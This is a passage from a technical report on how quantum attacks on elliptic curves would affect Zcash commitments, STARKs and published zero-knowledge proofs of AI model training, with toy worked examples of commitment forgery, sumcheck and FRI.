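The proposal addresses a different problem, which a new proof system alone would not solve. Suppose Zcash switched to proofs that withstand quantum attack and rebuilt its tree of commitments with a suitable hash function. The notes would still use Pedersen-style commitments, which stop being binding after a quantum break. In toy numbers, a cheater could create a note worth 4 with the random number 6, publish the commitment (13, 7), and then spend it as a note worth 9 using the random number 8. The new proof system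 would correctly accept this, because (13, 7) also opens to 9.

Hopwood and Grigg propose that wallets calculate the random number by hashing the note's contents together with a secret seed. In a future recovery protocol, owners would have to prove that they had calculated it this way. To pass off the note as worth 9, the cheat would need a seed that makes the hash equal 8. About one seed in 19 would work on the toy curve, but only about one in 2^254 on the real one.

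A cheat could also create many notes and look for two with the same commitment, which would take about 2^127 attempts. A known quantum algorithm needs fewer attempts in theory, but Hopwood and Grigg dismiss it as impossible to build, because it would need random access to a quantum memory of 2^92.3 bits.

Users have to adopt the new format before the cryptography is broken, because the random numbers in old notes don't depend on the notes' values. Zcash's *Quantum Recoverability* describes a new pool called Ironwood, in which every note uses this format from the start. It leaves the future proof system undecided and doesn't make today's payments secure against quantum computers. *As Bitcoin stumbles, Zcash surges 27% as it accelerates a quantum-resistant upgrade* (Grigera Naón, December 4, 2026) reported that Zcash was speeding up its transition.

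*Towards Native Post-Quantum Private ETH* argues that an attacker with a quantum computer could steal funds from a private payment system without anyone noticing. It therefore rejects some designers' view that protecting ciphertexts from later decryption is enough for now. Hopwood and Grigg likewise warn that forged money in a private pool might go undetected, and conclude that Zcash must switch off its old protocols well before such quantum computers might exist.

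An AI company with a Pedersen commitment to its weights has the same problem. If it later adopts a quantum-resistant proof system, the new proofs will be sound, but the company could still open the old commitment to weights it never trained. It could prepare by deriving the commitment's random number from a hash of the weights and a random 256-bit seed, as ZIP 2005 does for notes. The commitment's hiding would then depend on the hash function instead of being unconditional.

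### An inventory of one filing

Suppose the hospital company files a Groth16 proof that it trained its model only on approved patient records. It made the proof with a version of gnark older than 0.11.0, and that version added a commitment to ten secret 16-bit training settings to the proof. The filing also identifies the hospitals that supplied the records, only by unsalted hashes. The company attaches its training logs, encrypted to the regulator's elliptic-curve key. Later, it sends the weights to an inspector over a connection that uses only elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman.

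| Item | What hides the secret | After a discrete-logarithm break |
|---|---|---|
| The three points A, B and C of the proof | Two fresh random numbers | They reveal nothing that the extra gnark commitment doesn't. |
| Pedersen commitment to the weights | A random multiple of H | The weights stay hidden, but the company can open the commitment to others. |
| Merkle root of the patient records | 256 random bits in each record's hash | The records stay hidden. |
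| Generator of the random numbers | A 256-bit seed and a hash function | The random numbers stay unpredictable. |
| Extra gnark commitment | Only the number of possible settings | An attacker can calculate all ten settings. |
| Encrypted training logs | The regulator's secret key | Anyone with a copy of the filing can read them. |
| Weights sent to the inspector | The connection's secret key | Anyone who recorded the connection can read them. |
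| Hashes of the hospitals' names | Nothing, because anyone can hash a list of hospitals | The names were never secret. |
| Average loss on the test set | Nothing, because it is part of the statement | The loss was public from the start. |

An attacker who has the filing and a recording of the connection needs to compute only two discrete logarithms to read the logs and the weights. If both keys use a curve like Bitcoin's, the machine that Babbush and colleagues describe, which takes 18 minutes per logarithm, could compute both in 36 minutes.

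## How STARKs compare on soundness and on zero-knowledge

A company that wants its training proofs to stay hard to forge after a discrete-logarithm break can use STARKs. They contain no elliptic-curve points, so the attacks on Groth16 and PLONK don't apply. But a STARK hides its witness only if the prover adds random numbers in several places. Even then, its secrecy depends on a hash function, while Groth16's hiding is perfect.

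### A STARK for three training steps

If the one-weight model is trained again on the example x = 2 and y = 10, but with a step size of 1/8, each step moves the weight halfway to 5. A weight that starts at 13 moves to 9, 7 and then 6 in three steps. Each weight w and the next weight w′ satisfy 2w′ = w + 5. These four weights are the execution table. A real table has many columns and often millions of rows.

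Working modulo 17, the prover treats the weights as a polynomial's values at 1, 4, 16 and 13, where each point is 4 times the one before. Only one polynomial of degree 3 or less fits:

f(X) = 13 + 7X + 14X² + 13X³.

The training rule now means that 2f(4X) − f(X) − 5 is zero at X = 1, 4 and 16. This polynomial is therefore divisible by (X − 1)(X − 4)(X − 16), and the quotient is the constant 2. The prover evaluates f and the quotient at eight new points, which gives the first two rows below.

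| Point | 3 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 14 | 11 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 0 | 16 |
| Quotient | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quotient for a false last weight | 7 | 11 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 15 |

The prover hashes the entries into Merkle trees and sends the roots. The verifier then asks to see random positions. If it picks position 3, the prover opens f(3) = 1, f(12) = 12 and the quotient, 2. The verifier computes 2·12 − 1 − 5 = 18 and 2·(3 − 1)(3 − 4)(3 − 16) = 52. Both are 1 modulo 17, so the check passes.

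If the company falsely claims that the last weight is 12, it can still pass every check of this kind by computing the quotient separately at each position, which gives the last row of the table. If the claim were true, the quotient would be constant, but no constant matches more than one of those eight numbers. The verifier therefore also has to test that each committed table comes from a polynomial of low degree.

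The usual test is called FRI. The prover separates the even and odd powers of f, so that f(X) = (13 + 14X²) + X(7 + 13X²), and receives a random number, say 2. It then combines the two halves into a shorter polynomial in Y = X²:

(13 + 14Y) + 2(7 + 13Y) = 10 + 6Y modulo 17.

The new table has four entries because the two positions in each old pair, such as 3 and 14, have the same square. The verifier can check each new entry against two old ones. From f(3) = 1 and f(14) = 5, the even part is (1 + 5)/2 = 3 and the odd part is (1 − 5)/(2·3) = 5, so the new entry at Y = 9 should be 3 + 2·5 = 13. This matches 10 + 6·9 = 64, which is 13 mod 17. A second fold with the random number 5 gives 10 + 6·5 = 40, which is 6 mod 17, in every position. If the prover's first table is far from every low-degree polynomial, then almost certainly either the last table is not constant or some of the folds are wrong,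 and random checks find wrong folds.

### What a quantum forger would have to do

The public parameters of a STARK are only the field, the equations and the hash function, so there is no hidden number for Shor's algorithm to find. A forger can attack the Merkle tree or try to get queries that miss the errors in the proof.

To attack the tree, the forger needs a collision, two different entries with the same hash. The forger could then wait for the query and open whichever entry passes. Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 attempts on ordinary computers. A quantum algorithm by Brassard, Høyer and Tapp needs only about 2^85, but it requires the kind of enormous quantum memory that Hopwood and Grigg dismissed as impossible to build. The stablecoin survey *SoK* therefore recommends that developers replace vulnerable public-key cryptography first and keep hash functions of adequate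 length.

The other attack works because the verifier's challenges come from hashing the prover's messages. The forger can change a message slightly, hash again, and repeat until the queries miss every false entry. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2^−128, Grover's search reduces the expected work from about 2^128 attempts to about 2^64. At the speed assumed earlier for guessing patient records, the search would take almost nine billion years. Splitting it across a million machines would make it only a thousand times faster.

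STARK-like proofs were widely believed to resist quantum attack, but Chiesa, Manohar and Spooner pointed out in *Succinct Arguments in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2019) that no formal evidence supported this. They then proved a limit on a quantum attacker's chance of forging a proof, treating the hash function as a random function, or random oracle, that the attacker can query in superposition. An attacker who makes t queries succeeds with probability at most around t²ε + t³/2^λ, where ε is the chance of a lucky challenge and λ is the length of the hash in bits. The first term matches Grover's search and the second matches the collision algorithm, so no other attack in this model does much better.

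Their theorem requires round-by-round soundness, which means that a prover with a false statement is on course to be rejected at every stage, and each random challenge gives it only a tiny chance of changing that. According to PostQuantum, Block and co-authors later proved the necessary properties for FRI and for a model of the proof system Plonky2, but only sketched the argument for ethSTARK and RISC Zero.

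Two later results extend the theory. *How to Prove Post-Quantum Security for Succinct Non-Interactive Reductions* (Chiesa, Di et al., 2025) covers hash-based methods for building proofs about other proofs, which developers use to split up long computations. *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol et al., 2025) proves security when the verifier sends live challenges. The proof doesn't treat the hash as a random function, as long as the hash has a property somewhat stronger than collision resistance.

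None of these theorems certifies a particular piece of software, which may have bugs that an attacker can exploit without a quantum computer. PostQuantum reports that in March 2026 the security firm OtterSec disclosed such a bug in six proof systems. They had failed to hash a value before deriving a challenge from the messages, so a cheating prover could choose that value after seeing the challenge. Most of the fixes took one or two lines of code. The next month another firm, Trail of Bits, forged a proof of having a better quantum circuit than the one Babbush and colleagues had found. The proof system itself worked correctly, but the firm exploited bugs in the program whose execution was being proved.

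### How many queries are enough?

The 2^−128 in the forgery estimate depends on how many positions the verifier opens. To save space, many designers chose the number of positions using a conjecture that turned out to be false.

Extending a table through a polynomial, as in the toy example, is called Reed–Solomon coding. Suppose the extended table is four times as long as the original. Any two valid extended tables then differ in at least about three quarters of their positions. If a forger's table differs from every valid one in a share δ of positions, each query misses the differences with probability 1 − δ. The more distant the tables that the designer can safely count on, the fewer queries the verifier needs:

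| Distance δ in the security analysis | Chance that one query misses | Queries for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3/8, half the minimum distance | 5/8 | 189 |
| 1/2, the Johnson radius | 1/2 | 128 |
| Nearly 3/4, known as capacity | Just over 1/4 | About 64 |

The designer can't just assume the largest distance, because the verifier tests only a random combination of the columns. A forger might commit to columns that are far from valid but happen to combine into something close. Theorems about proximity gaps rule this out. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) explains that, roughly, if enough combinations f + z·g are close to the code, then f and g are close too. Researchers had proved this up to the Johnson radius and conjectured it up to capacity. In this example, relying on the conjecture halves the number of queries, which account for most of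 the proof's length.

Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved several versions of the conjecture, including ones behind FRI and its successors STIR and WHIR. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, then found a simple counterexample for tables like those STARKs use, whose points are successive powers of one number. The counterexample applies very close to capacity, at a distance proportional to 1/log n for a table of n entries.

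People disagree about how much the new results reduce security. Particle News' *ethereum sets 2026 security roadmap for zkevms with mandatory 128 bit standard*, a brief news digest, reports that systems claiming 100 bits may have had about 80. The podcast Zero Knowledge says, more mildly, that the results "slightly degrade conjectural security". If 80 is right, ordinary computers are the more immediate danger. Bitcoin's miners compute roughly 10^21 hashes a second, so hardware on that scale, built for the right hash function, could make 2^80 attempts in about 20 minutes. Grover's search would take more than 500 years, as it would for the patient record with 2^80 plausible versions.

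The Ethereum Foundation, which funds development of the Ethereum blockchain, responded by asking for security that rests on proved theorems, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*. Particle News lists its 2026 targets as 100 bits of provable security by mid-year, with proofs of up to 600 kilobytes, and 128 bits by the end of the year, with proofs under 300 kilobytes. In August, the foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) acknowledged that deployed systems fully reach their 128-bit target only if the conjectures hold. It also announced a public contest in which AI agents try to raise the proved security of one set of parameters and a computer checks every proof. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the questions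 behind this contest and a related million-dollar prize.

Opening more positions doesn't remove all the risk, because the random combination can also fail by chance. Suppose a table has n = 2^24 entries and the random numbers come from a field of q = 2^124 elements. Ignoring constants, the older theorems below the Johnson radius bounded the chance of this failure by n²/q, or 2^−76, however many positions the verifier opened. Ben-Sasson and colleagues improved the bound to n/q, or 2^−100. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) proposes combining the columns slightly differently, which lowers the chance to about 1/q, or 2^−124.

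Other mathematicians have recovered much of the original conjecture. *On Proximity Gaps for One-Point Algebraic Geometric Codes* (2026) reports that Jeronimo proved a version for prime fields that holds up to any fixed distance short of capacity, and that others have since improved it. This is compatible with the counterexamples, which get closer to capacity as the table grows. But Jeronimo's theorem bounds the chance of bad luck by n^c/q, where the exponent c depends on the distance from capacity. If c were 5, the bound in this example would be 2^120/2^124, or 1/16, so a useful bound would require a much larger field.

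A STARK designer can always fall back on the Johnson radius, though this makes the proof longer and may require a larger field. No such adjustment can protect Groth16 from a discrete-logarithm break. PostQuantum describes this as the difference between a structural break and a quantitative degradation.

### Newer hash functions

The estimates so far also assume that the best attack on the hash function is a generic search. This is reasonable for SHA-256, which cryptographers have studied since 2001, but many STARK systems use newer functions such as Poseidon, published in 2019. Poseidon consists of additions and multiplications in a finite field, so each hash needs only a few hundred equations, compared with tens of thousands for SHA-256. This difference matters when one STARK has to check another, because it must express thousands of hashes as equations.

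The same simple algebra gives an attacker a compact set of equations to try to solve, and cryptographers have had less time to look for shortcuts. *STARK-based Signatures from the RPO Permutation* (Atapoor, Delpech de Saint Guilhem and Al Kindi, 2024) describes a digital signature scheme based on one such function, Rescue Prime Optimized (RPO). The signer uses a zero-knowledge STARK to prove knowledge of a secret input that RPO turns into a public output. Anyone who learned to invert RPO could therefore forge other people's signatures, with or without a quantum computer. A regulator who accepts STARKs should ask which hash function each one uses, as well as its claimed bits of security.

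### Masking the table

The toy STARK hides none of its secret values. Its quotient always equals 13·(w − 5) modulo 17, where w is the starting weight, so the published value of 2 reveals that w is 13. In a realistic STARK without masking, every opened position gives one equation about each column's secret values. A hundred equations won't determine a column of a million unknowns, but they may be enough if all but a few of the values are already known, for example because the company changed only a few weights of a public model. An attacker can solve such equations today on an ordinary computer.

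The remedy is the one PLONK uses. With a random polynomial r(X), the masked version of f in the toy example is

f(X) + r(X)·(X⁴ − 1).

The verifier must not open any of the original points, where the random term vanishes.

PLONK needs only two or three random coefficients per polynomial, but a STARK verifier may open a hundred positions. Haböck and Al Kindi (2024), in *A note on adding zero-knowledge to STARKs*, work out how many coefficients are enough for each column of a common design:

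2·d·(e·a + b) + b.

Here b is the number of positions the verifier opens, and a is the number of random challenge points at which the prover, as in PLONK, also reveals the polynomials' values. The challenge points usually come from a larger field, each of whose elements consists of e ordinary field elements, so one value can reveal e numbers. The factor 2 appears because the rules connect neighbouring rows. The prover also splits the quotient into d pieces, and all the pieces at one point reveal as much as the whole quotient at d points. The extra b covers openings of the columns and of the quotient pieces that don't overlap.

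With d = 2, e = 4, a = 1 and b = 100, the prover needs 516 random coefficients per column. For a table with about a million rows, Haböck and Al Kindi's estimates imply that masking increases the arithmetic work by 5 to 7%. Another way of splitting the quotient lets the prover mask each piece directly, as the patched version of PLONK does. Each column then needs only 208 random coefficients, and the prover adds another 101 at each boundary between pieces.

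The number of coefficients has to grow with the number of queries. If a developer reacts to the failed conjecture by opening 200 positions instead of 100, the first formula requires 1,016 coefficients. If the developer forgets to increase the number of coefficients, the update strengthens soundness but may break zero-knowledge.

Folding creates another leak. Suppose the prover masks f with four random coefficients. (This needs a longer table than the toy field has room for, but the arithmetic is the same.) Each fold shortens r along with f. After the two folds described earlier, f has become 6, r has become a single number ρ, and the verifier sees the whole of

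6 + ρ(Y − 1).

Setting Y = 1 gives 6 for any ρ. This is an equation in the secret weights, and in the toy example it is enough to find all of them. To prevent this, the prover commits to one more polynomial, completely random and about as long as the masked columns, and adds it to the combination before folding starts.

Haböck and Al Kindi prove that with these measures the opened values and folds are perfectly zero-knowledge, as long as the challenges are honestly random. They also list earlier work with gaps in its treatment of zero-knowledge, including Plonky2, RISC Zero, Triton VM and Haböck's own summary of FRI. The software projects had fixed their gaps by the time the note appeared.

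### Salting the leaves

That theorem applies to an idealized protocol in which the verifier sees only the entries it queries. A real proof also contains the hash of each opened leaf's neighbour, and an attacker can use that hash to test guesses about the neighbour's contents, as with the unsalted patient records.

If the prover uses exactly as many random coefficients as the openings require, someone who guesses the whole table can check the guess without a quantum computer. They use the opened values to work out the coefficients that fit the guess, calculate the neighbouring entry, and hash it. If the result matches the hash in the proof, the guess was right. The former employee who could test guesses against an unpatched PLONK proof could do the same here.

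A salt of 256 random bits in each leaf prevents this. The proof reveals the salts of the opened leaves and keeps the rest secret.

### Secrecy that depends on the hash

If the hash is a random function, the zero-knowledge is statistical. A salted leaf looks like random bits to anyone who hasn't hashed that exact salt, and an observer who makes 2^100 classical queries to the hash finds a given leaf's salt with probability at most about 2^−156, however much other computing they do.

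A real hash function is a fixed, public program, so an observer with unlimited computing power could run it on every possible input. If the observer guesses a leaf wrongly, there is about a 37% chance that none of the 2^256 salts produces the published hash, even if the function behaves like a random one. With a hundred neighbouring leaves to check, a wrong guess about the whole table would pass every check with a probability of only about 10^−20. A salted STARK therefore contains information about the witness, unlike a Groth16 proof, though extracting it is infeasible.

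Collision-resistant hashing is enough for the soundness of STARKs, at least in the interactive version. It isn't enough for zero-knowledge, although Mallick and colleagues write that it is, because a collision-resistant function can still reveal part of its input. For example, if we take a collision-resistant function and append the first bit of its input to its output, the new function is still collision-resistant but reveals that bit. The salted leaves therefore need a hash function that also hides its input.

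In practice, this kind of hiding has lasted longer than collision resistance. PostQuantum notes that researchers published the first collision for the older hash function SHA-1 in 2017, but nobody has found a practical way to recover a long random input from a SHA-1 hash. If SHA-256 weakened in the same way, attackers would be able to forge proofs long before they could extract secrets from them. A proof's length also limits how much it can leak, because a 200-kilobyte file can't reveal more than 200 kilobytes about the witness. That is a tiny fraction of a large model, but it could include many patient records.

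Some applications need secrecy that lasts indefinitely. *On the Applicability of STARKs to Counted-as-Collected Verification* (Harrison and Haines, 2024) studies using STARKs to let the public check an election's tally while giving the published information everlasting privacy. With salted hashes, the votes would stay private for as long as the hash function kept hiding its inputs. That is probably long enough for a vote or a medical record, but it assumes the hash function will withstand decades of future research.

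### Systems with "ZK" in their name

Developers who use STARKs to speed up blockchains mainly want short proofs of correct computation, and their data is often public, so they can easily leave out masking and salting. *Proposal*, a 2025 post about letting Bitcoin check STARKs directly, acknowledges using "ZK" in the loose sense that Allen and colleagues criticized. It concerns proofs of the kind made by Stone, the predecessor of the Stwo prover.

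The same problem affects zkVMs, which prove that an ordinary computer program ran correctly. Jolt, a zkVM not based on STARKs, gained zero-knowledge only after its release, as a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM* announced. A company that plans to use SP1, RISC Zero, Plonky3 or Stwo on confidential training data therefore needs to confirm that the exact version and type of proof it will publish include masked columns, a random polynomial for the folds and salted leaves. A regulator can't check this by running the verifier, because a verifier can accept a proof that leaks information.

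### STARKs inside Groth16 proofs

Checking a STARK directly on Ethereum costs millions of units of gas, the measure of computing work that users pay for. To save money, developers often use Groth16 to prove that they have checked a valid STARK, and publish only the Groth16 proof, which costs about 270,000 units to check. The blogger 0xsoftboi explains in *The post-quantum proof that Shor breaks anyway* that the result no longer resists quantum attack, because a forger who has the outer proof's trapdoor can claim to have checked a STARK that doesn't exist. The proof that Babbush and colleagues published about their circuits has this design, with an SP1 proof inside a Groth16 one. Wrapping a STARK this way does improve secrecy. The inner STARK becomes part of the outer proof's witness, so Groth16 hides it perfectly even if it has no masking. This protection disappears if the company also publishes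 the inner STARK, and a contractor who does the wrapping can read whatever the inner STARK reveals.

The table compares the designs after a discrete-logarithm break, assuming an honest setup and correct software.

| Proof | Soundness | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Broken. One logarithm allows unlimited forgeries for one set of equations. | Perfect. |
| PLONK with KZG commitments | Broken. One logarithm allows unlimited forgeries for every computation that shares the setup. | Statistical in the patched version. An attacker can test guesses against proofs from the original version. |
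| Plain STARK | Holds if the hash function is secure and the verifier opens enough positions. | No guarantee, even before a break. |
| Masked and salted STARK | Same as for a plain STARK. | Holds as long as the hash function hides the salted entries. |
| STARK wrapped in Groth16 | Broken, because the forger needs no inner STARK. | Perfect for the outer proof, as long as the inner STARK stays private. |

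## What published proofs of training rest on

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) calls Groth16 completely infeasible for proving whole training runs because it would need massive amounts of memory. Researchers have mostly combined other ways of checking arithmetic with a separate commitment scheme, which usually determines how a discrete-logarithm break would affect the proof.

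### Auditing a finished language model

zkLLMPoT, the system of Liang and colleagues, proves how well a finished model performs and leaves out how the developer trained it. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and an acceptable range. The trainer then commits to the weights, and only after that does the auditor reveal the test texts. The trainer runs the model on them, reports the score, and proves that the committed weights produce it. The measure can also be the gap in loss between two groups of people, or the loss on one record that the auditor suspects the model has memorized.

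The proof works backwards from the score, one operation at a time, using a protocol called sumcheck. Suppose a secret table has the entries 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the trainer claims that they add up to 10. The polynomial g(X, Y) = 3 + X − 2Y takes these four values when X and Y are each 0 or 1.

- The trainer adds up the values for Y = 0 and Y = 1 and sends the result, 4 + 2X. The auditor checks that its values at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10. The auditor then picks a random X, say 5, where the value is 14.
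- The trainer sends g(5, Y) = 8 − 2Y. Its values at Y = 0 and Y = 1 are 8 and 6, which add up to 14 as they should. The auditor picks Y = 3, where the value is 2.

The auditor now only has to check that g(5, 3) is 2. A trainer who started with a false total would have had to send a wrong polynomial, and a wrong polynomial almost never agrees with the right one at a random point of a large field. Multiplying matrices means adding up products, so the same method covers most of a language model's arithmetic. A table with 2^23 entries takes 23 rounds.

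The auditor can't compute g(5, 3) because the table is secret, so the trainer has to open a commitment to the table. Liang and colleagues arrange each table as a grid and make a Pedersen commitment to each row on the BLS12-381 curve. The auditor combines the row commitments into one, and the trainer uses an inner-product argument to prove that a weighted sum of the combined row's entries has the claimed value.

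Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using one A100 graphics processor and a test text of 512 tokens. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the trainer does this only once per model. The proofs are 17 to 20 megabytes.

These times are totals for operations measured separately, and some of the operations' times are interpolated from other sizes. The inputs were synthetic integers in tables of the right dimensions, so the figures don't describe a complete proof about a trained model. The equations also leave out the training data, the backward pass (which calculates how to change each weight) and the optimizer (which changes it), so the system can't support the hospital rule.

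### A soundness bound with a discrete logarithm in it

Liang and colleagues prove that a cheating trainer gets a false score accepted with probability at most

ε ≤ Σ ε_a + ε_ipa + Adv_DL(t).

The first term is the sum of the errors of all the arithmetic checks, the second is the error of the inner-product arguments, and the third is the chance that an attacker with running time t can compute discrete logarithms on the curve. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the proof contains up to 1,926 checks, but their errors add up to less than 2^−209. The other two terms are about 2^−128 each, so the total is about 2^−127.

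After a discrete-logarithm break, Adv_DL(t) is 1, so the upper bound on the probability of cheating is slightly over 1 and gives no guarantee. The checks themselves are as reliable as before, since the 2^−209 term holds even against unlimited computing power.

An empty bound doesn't prove that anyone can cheat, but here the attack is easy to find. Take the toy curve again, with H = 7G and another public point K = (10, 6). Suppose the combined row contains 4 and 2, and its commitment is

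4G + 2K + 6H = (9, 1).

If the auditor's random weights are 3 and 5, the true value is 4·3 + 2·5 = 22, or 3 modulo 19. A trainer who knows that H = 7G can claim that the value is 9 by changing the first number in the row from 4 to 6, because 6·3 + 2·5 = 28, which is 9 modulo 19. The trainer also changes the random number from 6 to 3, which keeps the commitment the same because 4G + 6H and 6G + 3H both equal 8G.

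Because the trainer didn't need to know how K is related to G, one discrete logarithm is enough to open any commitment that uses these public points to any value, at almost any evaluation point the auditor picks. The trainer can start from a false score, use sumcheck to turn it into false claims about the tables, and then open the commitments to match. Requiring the trainer to commit before the auditor reveals the texts no longer prevents cheating. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which extra training lowered a model's loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A trainer who had skipped that training could now claim the 0.99.

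The break doesn't affect the hiding of the row commitments, which Liang and colleagues describe as perfect because each commitment includes its own random multiple of H. Their argument that the whole protocol is zero-knowledge is less formal than their soundness theorem and doesn't construct a simulator. An inner-product argument sends further curve points, which also need random terms, so someone should count the exposed values, as Sefranek did for PLONK.

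### Earlier systems that use curves

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used similar tools to prove actual training steps. Its commitments also follow the Pedersen design, in the same grid layout. Generating a proof took under a second per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters.

The main difficulty for zkDL was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU can't be written directly as additions and multiplications, so the prover supplies each number's size and a bit for its sign. For −3, the size is 3 and the bit is 0. The equations check that 3·(2·0 − 1) = −3 and that the output is 3·0 = 0. The same bit determines whether the backward pass lets a correction through. In the Pedersen scheme, only binding, which stops a prover from changing a committed value, relies on the hardness of discrete logarithms, though Sun and colleagues write that the scheme as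 a whole does. A break would let attackers forge zkDL proofs, but it wouldn't reveal the weights behind old ones.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which folds the proof of each training step into the next. The final proof is 1.36 megabytes however long the training lasts. In the February 2024 version, each step took 22 minutes to prove for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Kaizen also uses sumcheck, so its soundness under quantum attack depends on the polynomial commitments, which can be based on elliptic curves or on hashes.

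*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, which is used first to prove the training steps and then to answer questions about the data and weights. One test checked about a thousand training images for copyrighted ones, at an estimated cost of $108. ZKAudit runs on halo2, a relative of PLONK, with either KZG commitments or inner-product arguments. The KZG version relies on a public setup with more than 75 participants, and an attacker who could compute discrete logarithms would defeat that setup even if every participant was honest. The inner-product version has no setup trapdoor, but its commitments are binding only if discrete logarithms are hard to compute, so avoiding a trusted setup is not enough to make a system resistant to quantum attack.

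If a quantum attack breaks the proof system, a company using ZKAudit could prove the same training again with a quantum-resistant system and keep its original commitments, which is an advantage over zkDL. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest committing to the data and weights by publishing hashes, which stay binding under quantum attack. The hashes need random salts.

Secrecy is less certain for *ZKPROV* (2025), which proves where a language model's training data came from. It combines KZG commitments with HyperNova, which folds many steps into one proof. Its zero-knowledge argument is only computational, and one step relies on the hiding property of KZG commitments, because anyone who could tell real proofs from simulated ones could also defeat that property. If the commitments contain no random coefficients, anyone can use them to check guesses about the committed data, even without a quantum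 computer, and the argument gives no guarantee. With enough random coefficients, this step would hold even against a quantum attack.

### Systems that avoid curve commitments

The system of Garg and colleagues, also from 2023, is better protected against quantum attack than zkDL because it uses hash-based proofs and no elliptic-curve operations. It uses an approach called MPC-in-the-head (MPC stands for multiparty computation). The prover splits each secret into random shares and simulates several computers working on them together. For example, a weight of 4 modulo 19 could be split into 11 and 12. The prover commits to a record of everything each simulated computer saw, and the verifier inspects a few of these records at random. If the prover cheated, some of the records are inconsistent. A small number of shares reveals nothing about the secret, since 11 or 12 alone could be a share of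 any weight.

Inspecting full records would make the proof as large as the training computation, so Garg and colleagues replace the arithmetic parts of the records with short proofs. They tested this on logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with 262,144 training examples of 1,024 features each. Ordinary training took about a second, while producing the proof took more than an hour, and the proof was nearly 350 megabytes.

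*Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation* (Ray and El Jazmi, 2025) uses a STARK to prove the backward pass and claims quantum security and "complete zero-knowledge". Soundness against quantum attack is plausible for a STARK with a secure hash function and enough queries. "Complete" isn't a standard grade of zero-knowledge, and secrecy depends on whether the virtual machine that makes the proof masks its tables and salts its hashes.

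Interactive systems need a verifier who stays online. One such system, Confidential-DPproof (2024), proves that training followed differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record. According to Liang and colleagues, it took 100 hours for a model with only 41,000 parameters and left no proof that anyone else could check.

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster interactive system for models made of decision trees. The system relies on vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), which gives the prover and verifier matching secret numbers. Suppose the verifier has a secret key of 5 and the number 30 for one committed value. If the value is 4, the prover has the tag 30 + 5·4 = 50. To change the value to 9, the prover would need the tag 75, which it can't calculate without the key.

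Computing discrete logarithms doesn't reveal the key unless the two sides used elliptic curves to set up these numbers. If they did, a prover who breaks the setup in time might learn the key and cheat, violating soundness. Someone who recorded the session might also recover the prover's random numbers and use them to learn the secrets, violating zero-knowledge. The effect on Confidential-DPproof likewise depends on its commitments and on how the two sides start their session.

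Melissaris and colleagues also warn that some earlier proofs about machine learning had soundness gaps that a cheating prover could exploit without a quantum computer. Arithmetic in a finite field wraps around, so 60 + 60 is 19 modulo 101. If the equations don't restrict the size of intermediate results, the prover can use this to make a large number look small.

### A plan for frontier training

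*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for verifying training runs the size of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, starting weights and training procedure. During training, the developer publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results, while devices on the network record the traffic between servers. The auditor then picks random steps and entries, and the developer uses a STARK-based virtual machine to prove them correct.

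Unlike most of the earlier systems, this one would check the floating-point arithmetic that the graphics processors performed. It would also hide the model's architecture.

The protocol's soundness bound has terms for the hash commitments, the STARKs, the random sampling, and the auditor's signature on the final record of the run. The sampling term is by far the largest, and it is the same whether or not the developer has a quantum computer. If 1% of the steps are wrong and the auditor samples 1,000, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. But if the developer inserts a forbidden batch of data into just one step out of 100,000, the same auditor has only a 1% chance of picking that step.

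The signature term is easy to overlook, but if the auditor signs with an elliptic-curve key, a discrete-logarithm break sets this term to 1. The bound then guarantees nothing, even though the rest of the system uses hashes. An auditor with its own copy of the record would notice a substitute, but anyone who relied on the signature could be fooled. A quantum-resistant signature would solve this.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also allow the result to be wrapped in a Groth16 proof, but an attacker could forge that outer proof after a quantum break of Groth16. They aim for computational zero-knowledge and acknowledge that they can't yet claim a clean 2^−128 security level for it.

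### After a discrete-logarithm break

The table assumes correct software and enough random terms wherever a system needs them, unless it says otherwise.

| System | What it relies on | Soundness after a break | Zero-knowledge after a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Secret shares and hash-based proofs | Holds if the hash function is secure. | Holds if the hash function hides its inputs. |
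| zkDL, by Sun and colleagues (2023) | Pedersen commitments | Broken. | Holds, because the commitments hide perfectly. |
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) | Sumcheck and polynomial commitments | Broken with curve-based commitments, but not with hash-based ones. | Holds if the commitments still hide their contents. |
| ZKAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) | halo2, plus hashes of the data and weights | Broken, though the hashes stay binding. | Holds if the hashes are salted. |
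| Confidential-DPproof (2024) | A live session with the verifier | Depends on the commitments and the session's setup. | Depends on the commitments and the session's setup. |
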